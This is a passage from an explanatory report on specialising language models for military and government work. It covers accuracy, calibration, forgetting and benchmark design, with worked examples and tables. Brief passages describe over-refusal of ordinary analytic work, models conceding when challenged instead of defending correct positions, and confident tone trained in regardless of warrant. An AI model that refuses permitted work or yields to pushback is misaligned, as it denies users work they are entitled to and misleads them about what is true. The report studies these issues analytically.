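# Accuracy and reliability when general-purpose language models are specialised for government work

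## Specialised language models in government, and what makes one reliable

A specialised language model is a general-purpose model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a developer has trained further on material from one field. Governments want such models because commercial ones are trained mostly on public text, which contains little about a particular army's acronyms, forms and doctrine. Since 2025 the United States military has bought and hosted commercial models for its own staff, and has worked with companies to retrain some of them. Developers generally judge the further training by how many questions in the field the model then answers correctly, but a model can improve on this measure while becoming less reliable.

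A specialised model can make fewer errors than a general one and still leave more errors undetected. In an invented example, an intelligence office puts 1,000 questions to a general model, meaning the model before any specialisation, and each answer comes with a confidence figure. An analyst checks the low-confidence answers and the office accepts the rest, an arrangement called selective review. The general model gets 200 answers wrong. Of these, 150 have low confidence, so the analyst catches them, and the office accepts the other 50. The office then tries a specialised model, which gets only 120 answers wrong, but just 30 of those have low confidence, so the office accepts 90 wrong answers.

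So the more accurate model passes on 80% more errors. The sum is the number of errors times the share that goes unflagged: 200 × 0.25 for the general model, 120 × 0.75 for the specialised one. To do no worse than its predecessor, the specialised model would have to attach low confidence to at least 70 of its 120 errors. The ranking also depends on there being an analyst. If nobody checks anything, the office takes in 200 errors from one model and 120 from the other, and the specialised model is the better choice. (The example ignores how many *correct* answers each model flags. That number sets the analyst's workload, and a model with low confidence in everything would let no error through and save nobody any time.)

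### How developers make and specialise a language model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a broad body of text. At each position, it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of instructions with good replies and on human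 judgements about which of two replies is better, to produce the general-purpose model.

Specialisation repeats the same training process on narrower material. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in raw documents from the field, such as manuals, cables and incident reports. This suits an agency that has a lot of text but few worked answers. Fine-tuning uses examples, usually a question paired with the answer an expert would give, and normally penalises the model only for errors in predicting the words of the answer.

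In preference training, people or a second language model compare two replies to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. This does not require an expert answer for the model to copy. Reinforcement training is similar, but the model produces many attempts, a person or a program scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Both methods train the model to produce whatever scores well, so if graders prefer a firm tone, the model will use one even in answers that do not warrant it.

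Any of these can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the change with less computing power. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Where the model has a large table of weights W, the specialised version uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing BA restores the general model exactly, which makes it easy to compare the two. A small addition can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because it acts on every input.

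Several products sold as government models involve no further training. One is secure hosting, where the vendor runs an unchanged copy of its commercial model in a government-approved data centre, perhaps with no internet connection. Another is retrieval, where software searches a store of documents when a question comes in and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The answer can then draw on last week's intelligence report even though the model's weights have not changed. A vendor can also write standing instructions that the model receives before every question, or loosen the filters around the model. Users may notice a large difference after any of these changes.

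An evaluator can treat existing test results for the commercial model as a fair guide to a hosted copy with unchanged weights, making some allowance for instructions and filters. After further training, those results are only a starting point, because the model uses the same weights for every answer. Training on ordnance manuals can therefore alter its French, its arithmetic or its confidence in its guesses.

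### Accuracy, generality, robustness and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions in a stated set that a model answers correctly, and the figure means very little without that set. Generality is the range of tasks on which a model performs usefully. A specialised model has lost generality if it does worse outside its field than it did before specialisation.

Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs are reworded, degraded, manipulated or drawn from new situations. A transcript full of radio static is a degraded input. A document that an adversary has planted is a manipulated one. Calibration is agreement between confidence and correctness: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. (Evaluators have several ways to measure it, and these can disagree.)

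These four properties often occur together, since a better model tends to be better all round, but they can occur separately. Each of the invented models below has only one of the four. For simplicity, each model assigns the same confidence to all its answers in the field.

| Invented model | Right answers in its field | Same questions, garbled | Right answers in other fields | Confidence given to every answer in its field |
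|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate only | 90% | 45% | 20% | 100% |
| General only | 40% | 20% | 75% | 90% |
| Robust only | 40% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Calibrated only | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The first model would win most procurement contests that used only clean questions from one field. The third is robust only in the sense that garbling the questions does not lower its already poor score. Robustness here describes how performance changes under harder conditions, so an evaluator has to consider it alongside the starting score.

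The last row can be misleading. A model that puts 40% confidence on every answer and is right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an analyst find the errors. Selective review works only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The specialised model in the 1,000-question example did not meet this condition.

All four properties concern the answers a model gives. Refusal, where a model declines to do what the user asked, can change independently of them. An intelligence analyst may well consider a model broken if it refuses to summarise a report on explosives, however accurate its answers are.

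### Which government models have specialised weights

The current American programme took shape in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded prototype contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) gave the purpose as agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps using software tools, and did not mention retraining. The contracts later became public through a lawsuit, and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four contain the phrase "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". They also let the companies receive the military's own benchmark datasets. Refinement might mean new weights, but it might equally mean better instructions and software around the old ones, and the government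 blacked out its descriptions of the later deliverables. Anthropic was more explicit about its own award, saying it planned "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data".

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for government, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge describes "dedicated models" for national security users and distinguishes them from the commercial Claude. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic says these models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, and are better with intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to the agencies.

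Anthropic does not explain in its product announcement how it made Claude Gov refuse less often and understand dialects better. Different instructions or looser filters could reduce refusals. It is hard to improve command of a dialect that way, so Anthropic probably trained the weights further, but this is an inference from the announcement. The Pentagon is phasing out Claude Gov after a contract dispute over permitted uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

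ChatGPT Mil is harder to categorise. It went live on 31 August 2026 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. In February, OpenAI had promised a "custom version of ChatGPT" running in government cloud infrastructure (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work began that month on a version fit for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the threshold of classification. The Pentagon described the core features to Vincent (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026) as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. A custom GPT is a set of saved instructions, often with documents attached, and needs no new weights.

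All of this is consistent with an unchanged model running in a secure building, but it does not rule out further training. OpenAI committed not to use data from the portal to train its "public or commercial models", which would still allow training a model that only the government uses.

OpenAI appears to have such a model, or to have discussed one. The contract papers in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) list the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" as a deliverable. One version defines these as models designed for national security use. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this version was a draft, and they dispute a phrase in it about refusals. But the same heading appears in the agreement of 27 February 2026 for classified networks, with all the text beneath it blacked out.

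The other two products on GenAI.mil are Google's Gemini, available since the portal opened in December 2025, and Grok for Government, which arrived on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the portal had 1.7 million users by then, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the products specialised versions, and journalists commonly write of "military" or "government-tuned" models. These labels describe the product and are weak evidence of whether the model's weights were changed. The feature the Pentagon advertised for Grok, for instance, was a choice of reasoning levels (auto, fast and expert), which is an ordinary product setting.

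The Army offers a cleaner contrast because it has tried both approaches. Its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began prototyping a chatbot called CamoGPT in 2024, and thousands of soldiers and staff use it daily for answers that draw on Army doctrine and training materials, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, says in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that the team trains no models and instead hosts published ones from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. The doctrine must therefore reach CamoGPT some other way, most likely through retrieval. Doyle wanted to go further, and expected an Army-specific model to be much better at recognising Army acronyms and giving recommendations founded in doctrine.

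EdgeRunner-Camo, which the company EdgeRunner AI and the same Army centre announced in August 2026, is a model of that kind. EdgeRunner certainly changed the model's weights, because it fine-tuned them on Army data, including data from CamoGPT. It used a secure training environment for controlled unclassified information. The model runs on local machines with no outside connection. *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the company's announcement as reprinted in Intelligence Community News, reports up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests. That is close to the 40% drop for the invented specialised model, from 200 errors to 120. Neither figure measures how many of the remaining errors would carry low confidence.

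An earlier model from the same company has a fuller public record. Madigan, McLaurin and colleagues (2025) describe EdgeRunner 20B, which they made by fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can test at least the starting model in the before-and-after comparison. This is impossible with Claude Gov, which only agencies working in classified settings can use. Interest in such models extends beyond the United States. *SALUTE* (2026), a project on testing and adapting language models for defence, received 96% of its support from the South Korean company Hanwha Systems.

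None of these developers has said publicly that it trained a model on classified text, although the models do work with such text. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to deploy their systems on classified networks. A model on such a network can use a classified document included in a question to produce an answer without any change to its weights.

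In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model and the classified data would be brought together in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would change the model's weights, which raises the question of who could later extract that information.

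The report was the first known indication that makers of language models might train on classified data directly. If that is right, Anthropic built Claude Gov without training it on classified text. The official also said that the Pentagon would first run a trial on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. The choice of measure will matter, because if the Pentagon counts only correct answers, it will prefer the model that let 90 errors through.

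## Accuracy: what a higher score on military tasks shows

Further training on military text usually raises a model's score on military questions, partly because the model learns the vocabulary. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, asked the same questions of a model they had trained on U.S. Army publications and of Zephyr, a general model of similar size. After a question about defensive tasks, they asked for more about "retrograde". Zephyr explained the apparent backward motion of planets, while the Army model described an organised movement away from the enemy. Zephyr also described Class III and Class V supplies as consumables and repair parts, but in the Army they are fuel and ammunition.

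A specialised model can also learn facts that are rare in general training text or missing from it. The published description of racineai's *Mistral-Military-24B*, a French-first defence model from 2026, gives an example. Asked which small four-rotor drone French infantry sections use for close reconnaissance, the earlier general model named the Patroller, a far larger long-endurance aircraft. The specialised model correctly named the NX70. Unpublished material should offer more room for such gains, because a general model cannot have seen it. But both of these models learned only from public documents, so their results are weak evidence of what training on unpublished material would achieve.

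Scores also rise when a model learns the form of answer that a test expects, and this effect can be very large. Ruiz and Sell, of the Army's Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), built a set of tests called MilBench. Their software uses only the five word fragments that the model rates most likely to come next. It keeps those that are permitted answers (such as "B") and counts the most probable one as the reply. A model with no permitted answer in its top five gets no credit, even if it could have answered the question correctly.

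After training on Army publications alone, TRACLM-v2, the second version of TRAC's model, answered 3.3% of Army exam questions correctly, which is far worse than guessing. TRAC then fine-tuned it on about 52,000 general questions and answers, none specific to the Army, and the score rose to 57.7%. The extra stage raised the score by teaching the model to answer questions using what it already knew, rather than by teaching it doctrine.

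An evaluator can separate knowledge from format by comparing the specialised model with a version of the same starting model that already follows instructions, and by putting a few worked examples in that version's prompt. If the specialised model still scores higher, its lead is better evidence of knowledge. Format has some value of its own, since a staff officer may well want a running estimate laid out under the Army's usual headings, but a template in the prompt can often achieve that without any training.

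### TRACLM and the MilBench tests

TRAC became interested in Army language models during a large experiment in October 2022, when it used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks and found that the model handled jargon poorly. It later downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified publications from the Army's website. They contained about 82 million tokens (word fragments), whereas pretraining uses trillions.

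For TRACLM-v1, TRAC trained a 3-billion-weight model with one pass over the raw text. For TRACLM-v2, it cleaned the text, switched to Meta's Llama-2-7b, made five passes and added the general questions and answers. Because this version struggled with follow-up questions, TRAC built TRACLM-v3 by having a larger model turn the publications into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, mixing in 300,000 general ones, and fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the combined set. Scores on the Army exam questions rose from 31.5% for v1 to 57.7% for v2 and 69.9% for v3. TRAC changed the starting model, the data and the training method each time, so these scores don't show how much the Army text contributed to the improvement.

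MilBench has five military tests. Four come from an older collection called MilGLUE and have 10,000 items each. In one, the model fills in a missing word. In the other three, it judges whether one sentence follows another, whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The fifth test is the Combined Army Test Bank, 577 multiple-choice questions that instructors wrote for students at West Point and the Army's staff college. TRAC also ran MMLU, a widely used test of general academic knowledge.

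| Model | Next-sentence reasoning | Army exam questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 | 85.6% | 69.9% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 75.1% | 60.8% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 84.6% | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.5% | 72.9% | 66.6% |

TRACLM-v3 scores 26 points higher than Llama-3 on next-sentence reasoning and 3 points lower on the exam. These gaps don't isolate the effect of Army training, because the two models started from different weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which started from the same weights as TRACLM-v3, already scores nearly 16 points higher than Llama-3 on next-sentence reasoning, so TRAC's own training can account for only about 10 of the 26 points.

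By the same comparison, TRAC's training adds 9 points on the exam, more than chance would explain. A score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), about 1.9 points here, so two models of equal ability could easily differ by 5 points. Chance could therefore explain the 3-point deficit to Llama-3, which is about 17 questions.

It is less clear that the 9 points reflect Army knowledge. TRACLM-v3 also gained 9 points on MMLU, and Army manuals do not cover most of what MMLU tests. The 300,000 general training pairs may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Mistral v0.3, a later general release that TRAC did not train, is a useful comparison. It scores within about a point of TRACLM-v3 on next-sentence reasoning but 5.6 points lower on the exam. That gap is probably the best evidence in the table that the model learned something from the Army publications,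 though TRACLM-v3 is also 3 points ahead on MMLU.

Next-sentence reasoning is the test that most resembles TRACLM-v3's training. One of the model's six types of training example was a passage from an Army publication, cut off partway, with the remainder as the answer. If a test item came from one of those publications, its two sentences had already appeared together in the training data. A model can also do well on the test through familiarity with the style of doctrine. Another model on TRAC's leaderboard, axon-7b-policy-v0.2, scored 86.5% on next-sentence reasoning and only 57.9% on the exam, so a high score on next-sentence reasoning doesn't require much Army knowledge.

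The sentence-similarity test is worse, because six quite different models, including TRACLM-v2 and TRACLM-v3, all scored between 73.3% and 73.9%. One possible explanation is that about 74% of the items have the same right answer and the models mostly gave it.

### Specialised models against newer general ones

racineai made Mistral-Military-24B by training the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small 3.1 on about 4 billion tokens of public military text in 30 languages, almost fifty times as much as TRAC had. It then merged the new weights with those of Mistral's instruction-following version. On racineai's own test of 561 open-ended questions, accuracy was 57.6%, against 50.9% for the model labelled "base". The difference is about 38 more right answers, slightly more than chance would explain. Some of the gain could again come from format. If "base" means the raw model, merging in the instruction-following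 weights might have raised the score without any military text.

Newer general models did better still. GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 72.4%, and these are the small, cheap members of their families. Specialisation added about 7 points, while Gemini 3 Flash scored another 15 above the specialised model. The specialised model did beat some recent competitors, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 48.1%. Similarly, the 8-billion-weight defence model from *SALUTE* scored 86.0% on that project's multiple-choice questions, ahead of other models of its size but behind GPT-5 at 92.2%.

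General models can also pass a demanding military examination designed for people. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, put four commercial models through the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. The models had none of the college's course materials. Three faculty panels asked each one two or three questions from the official list, then improvised follow-ups. All four passed. Claude averaged 3.98 on a scale that ends at 4.33, which is an A, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, a B+. (Confusingly, the college named its project MilBench too. It has no connection with TRAC's.)

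The models made some factual mistakes that specialisation might fix. ChatGPT presented an outdated acquisition process as current, and Gemini gave the wrong name for the joint forces' operating concept. Retrieving an up-to-date document might fix these mistakes just as well. The examiners also noticed that every model conceded when challenged instead of defending its position, and more facts seem unlikely to fix that.

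### From a test score to useful work

A higher score on military tasks shows that a specialised model would be more useful only under four conditions, any of which can fail. The questions must represent the job, the model must not have seen the test in training, the grader must mark answers correctly, and the comparison must be with the best model available.

Multiple-choice questions test only a small part of staff work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage of planning at which a staff reads the orders and intelligence and works out what the problem is. Each model read ten to twelve invented documents and wrote a brief. A judge model (a language model that grades another's answers) then checked the brief against expert requirements. There were 1,257 requirements across ten scenarios.

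The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. About 60% of the missed points were plain omissions. A multiple-choice exam cannot detect an omission, because the right answer is always among the options. If a model leaves out facts from documents it has just received, more training on doctrine may not help much. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so it's hard to know how bad 62% is.

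A more realistic task does not guarantee a more informative score. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) let models open maps, orders and spreadsheets from one training scenario to answer 60 questions, with a limit of ten steps per question. GPT-4o scored 58%, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22%. The newer model tended to write at length about what it would do and run out of steps, so the ranking depended heavily on the step limit, which any user could change. GPT-4o also did better on the hardest questions (75%) than on the easiest (40%), because models often tried to answer the easy ones without opening the files.

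A test does not have to resemble a job to predict performance on it, and the Army has long used written exams to assess officers. A developer can therefore defend a test that doesn't resemble military work by showing that higher-scoring models go on to do better work. There is very little evidence of that kind for military language models, and Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues point out in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that it remains unclear what criteria a benchmark must meet to reflect public-sector requirements.

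Contamination means that test questions have got into a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would get a share p of the others right, it scores c + (1 − c)p. For memorisation alone to explain TRACLM-v3's 9-point gain on the exam, the model would have to have memorised about 23% of the questions. There is no sign that this happened, since TRAC trained it on publications and not on exams. However, TRAC took the staff-college questions from online study guides, which could be in the training data of any model trained on web text.

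Evaluators have tried several ways to stop models from being tested on material they have already seen, none of them complete. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and dropped any scenario that a model appeared to recall. But the more rigorous of their two checks needs a model's word probabilities, so they could run it only on open models, which excluded the three highest scorers, all closed. The scenarios in MA-Bench were new and unpublished when the models were tested, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have since released them, so later models may train on them. JointStaffBench, a 2025 test of Joint Staff knowledge, is open only to eligible government and allied personnel, according to *SALUTE*. That makes leaks less likely but prevents most outsiders from checking the questions.

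The developer's best answer here is that the specialised and general models share the same pretraining, so a leak on the web helps both and largely cancels out of the comparison. This is right, as far as it goes. It does not cover text that the developer added afterwards, which is why the overlap between TRAC's publications and the next-sentence test matters more than the study guides do. (Learning the contents of a manual is of course the purpose of the training. The problem is learning the test items.)

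Free-text answers need a grader, and graders make mistakes. In MA-Bench, four trained planners marked a sample of the same items as the judge model, and the judge agreed with the planners' majority 78% of the time. The planners failed 66% of the items and the judge failed 57%, so they would agree on 0.66 × 0.57 + 0.34 × 0.43, or 52%, by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, here (0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.54. The planners' average kappa with one another was only 0.43, so the judge was about as good as a human planner, on a task where human planners often disagree. Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of 0.21, on whether a brief contained a critical mistake, partly because the marking scheme for those items was confusing.

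Grading errors do less harm to a comparison if the judge makes them at the same rates for both models. If the judge passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones, a model with true accuracy p scores sp + f(1 − p), and the measured gap between two models is (s − f) times the true gap. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.2, a true 10-point lead is measured as 7 points, and the better model still scores higher. But the specialised model might write its wrong answers in such convincing doctrinal language that the judge passes 30% of them instead of 20%. If its true accuracy is 60%, this raises its score by 4 points with no improvement in accuracy.

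A judge model may also favour answers from itself or related models. In WARBENCH, all three judge models were among the nine that Li and colleagues tested, and they took first, second and fourth place, though this may be because they are strong models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured this bias in their own judges and found that it was at most 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

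Developers can fairly reply that human graders are not fully reliable either. All eight War College examiners knew that they were talking to a machine, and one gave grades averaging in the A range but predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey afterwards. Ruiz and Sell credit TRACLM-v3 with perfect recall of the Army's eight principles of sustainment, but the model's list includes "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration". racineai avoided the need for judgement by having software match each answer against the expected text. This method is perfectly consistent, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the wording is unexpected.

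A developer can easily choose the wrong comparison model, or choose one that makes its own model look good. Mistral-Military-24B compares well with its predecessor but poorly with Gemini 3 Flash. Palnitkar and colleagues left GPT-5 out of their results because its interface could not handle the test, so their table does not show what the best model of the time could do.

The developer's reply to this, probably the strongest of the four, is that an agency cannot always use the best model. Gemini runs in Google's data centres, while a 24-billion-weight open model can run on a machine the agency owns, with no outside connection. The relevant comparison is then with the best general model the agency could run in the same place, with the same documents available through retrieval. On a disconnected laptop, that may be another small open model, and a gain of 7 points over it could be worth having.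 For an office with access to GenAI.mil, the relevant comparison is with the current commercial models on the portal.

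## Generality: what a model forgets when trained on a narrow field

Training a model further on military text can make it worse at tasks outside the military. Researchers call this forgetting. They can measure it as the rise in the model's average loss on a sample of tasks from before the specialisation. Loss is the same penalty used in training, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If a general model gives 80% probability to the right answer to a chemistry question, its loss is 0.22. If the specialised model gives that answer 50%, its loss is 0.69. Forgetting on this question is therefore 0.47, even if the specialised model still picks the right answer. Test scores are a cruder measure because they change only when the model's answer changes.

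Forgetting happens because all tasks share the same weights and the training objective covers only the new tasks. Each training step changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on a batch of new examples (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If h is the gradient of the loss on old tasks, the step changes that loss by about −η(g · h). The old tasks therefore improve when g and h point in similar directions and get worse when they point in opposing directions. Training does not correct this damage, because the objective does not include the old tasks.

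Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model with 2 million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1,000. After learning each new task, the model could no longer do the earlier ones. When they mixed examples of the earlier tasks into each stage, the model kept all four skills, so it had enough capacity for all of them.

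However, a model's capacity to store information is limited. Language models of the usual design can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 2 to 4 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on mixed English and Spanish text until it was nearly full. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when they penalised changes to its old predictions. A model that had seen far less text in pretraining could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. This is awkward for armies that want to run a model on a disconnected laptop, which needs a small model, because developers often train small models on a great deal of text for their size.

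### A limit on forgetting at each training step

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved an upper limit on how much a model can forget in one step, and based a training method called FINCH on it. The proof assumes plain gradient descent (the −ηg rule above), bounded inputs and weights, and limits on the slope and curvature of the curves the network applies to its internal signals.

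The average loss on old tasks cannot rise by more than the largest change in log p on any single old example. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a change from slope and curvature, limits that change to C₁η‖g‖ + C₂η²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient on the new batch and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network.

The remaining task is to relate ‖g‖ to the loss. The gradient on a training example depends on the gap between the probabilities the model predicts and the correct ones. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that gap is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. Putting this into the previous expression, and absorbing the extra constant into C₁ and C₂, gives

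forgetting in one step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where L is the current loss on the new batch. The first term dominates when η is small. At a fixed learning rate, a batch with a loss of 4 therefore has about twice the limit of a batch with a loss of 1. High losses are typical early in training, when the new material is least familiar.

FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting η = κ/√L, where κ is a number the developer chooses. The weights move cautiously while the loss is high and faster as it falls. (In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.)

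The theorem gives only an upper bound on forgetting, so a batch with a high loss might leave the old tasks untouched, or even improve them. Prashant and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, so actual forgetting could be far below it. The bound on total forgetting also grows with the number of steps. Their experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate algorithm than the one in the proof. The theorem is a good reason to try the method, but the case for using it depends on the experiments.

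It is hard to turn such mathematics into a guarantee about a particular fact. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how each of 64 protected facts responded to small changes in a model's weights. These measurements closely predicted the effects of other small changes, with correlations of at least 0.974 at a low learning rate, but five predictions of forgetting based on them failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. A more cautious bound held in all 112 test conditions, but it could certify only facts whose responses stayed fairly stable during training, and most of the runs lasted 40 steps.

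### What FINCH, LoRA and weight averaging preserved

To test FINCH, Prashant and colleagues trained models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. This resembles training a model on unpublished government material, because the facts cannot have been in its earlier training data. They then ran four general tests: two of common sense, MMLU for general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights.

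| Training method | Accuracy on new facts | Change in MMLU | Change in IFEval | Average change, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | −9.4 | −9.6 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | −9.1 | −7.4 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | 82.5% | −7.2 | −37.8 | −15.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

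Models trained with FINCH learned about as much as those given ordinary fine-tuning and lost almost nothing on these tests. FINCH reduced the damage to calibration but did not eliminate it. On Llama-3-8B, it reached 84.3% with an average change of −1.2, compared with 83.3% and −9.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion weights.

The table probably makes the competing methods look worse than they are. Prashant and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which favours aggressive training. This affects weight averaging most, because it mixes the two models' weights as (1 − a) × general + a × specialised, and the developer would normally choose a to balance old and new skills. Weight averaging did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on Llama-3-8B it lost 20.2 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models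 at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) also found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, does not always cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, despite its reputation. It caused modestly less in the FINCH experiments, but when Marek and colleagues trained a small general model on mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA's clearest advantage is that the agency can switch off the added weights, so if the model has become poor at French, users can put French questions to the original model.

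### Replay

Replay addresses the cause of forgetting directly by putting old tasks back into the training objective. The developer minimises the loss on the new material plus λ times a penalty on old material, where a larger λ protects the old tasks more strongly. The old material is hard to get because most developers of general-purpose models do not release their pretraining data.

Marek and colleagues had the model write its own replay data. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages much like pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report and an essay on Cinderella. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes in its predictions on the passages it had written. The model learned Verilog and kept nearly all its accuracy on three science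 and general-knowledge tests. Replay also made high learning rates safe, so training took fewer steps.

The penalty matters as much as the text. When Marek and colleagues trained the model to predict the words in passages from another developer's corpus, it forgot more than it did without replay, probably because it now had a second unfamiliar body of text to learn. Penalising changes in its predictions on the same passages instead worked well. Replaying text the model wrote itself probably leaves a gap too, though they did not test for it. A model that rarely writes Pashto unprompted would generate little text to protect its Pashto.

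### SALUTE and its general average

*SALUTE* used replay at every stage of building a defence model. The project started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and collected 8,119 public documents, mostly American doctrine and regulations. Removing duplicates and the 15% of passages that scored lowest for quality left about 107 million tokens.

Continued pretraining made one pass over this text, with 10.2 million tokens of general web text mixed in. Fine-tuning used 255,000 questions and answers that a language model had written from doctrine and ten years of defence news. The developers added 939,000 general examples for the first two passes but only 100,000 for the final pass, which raised the defence share from 21% to 72%. Preference training then used 19,000 defence pairs and 273,000 general ones. In each defence pair, the preferred reply came from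 the fine-tuning data and the other was a deliberately flawed version of it.

| Stage completed | Open-ended defence questions (0–100) | Multiple-choice defence questions | General average as reported | Average on the five shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw model) | 56.0 | 72.0% | 63.95 | 63.95 |
| Continued pretraining | 60.7 | 78.5% | 62.96 | 62.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.5 | 85.1% | 61.72 | 61.09 |
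| Preference training | 64.5 | 86.0% | 64.69 | 63.44 |

The defence scores rise at every stage, but some of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of the questions, because the same process generated the training and test questions (from different passages). The reported general average also rises, from 63.95 for the raw model to 64.69 for the final one, but the two averages cover different tests. The final average includes an IFEval score of 70.97, which pulls it up. The developers did not run IFEval on the raw model because it tests a skill that raw models lack.

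Five tests have scores for both models: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate science). In that order, the averages are:

- Raw model: (76.94 + 50.99 + 64.41 + 85.67 + 41.74) / 5 = 63.95
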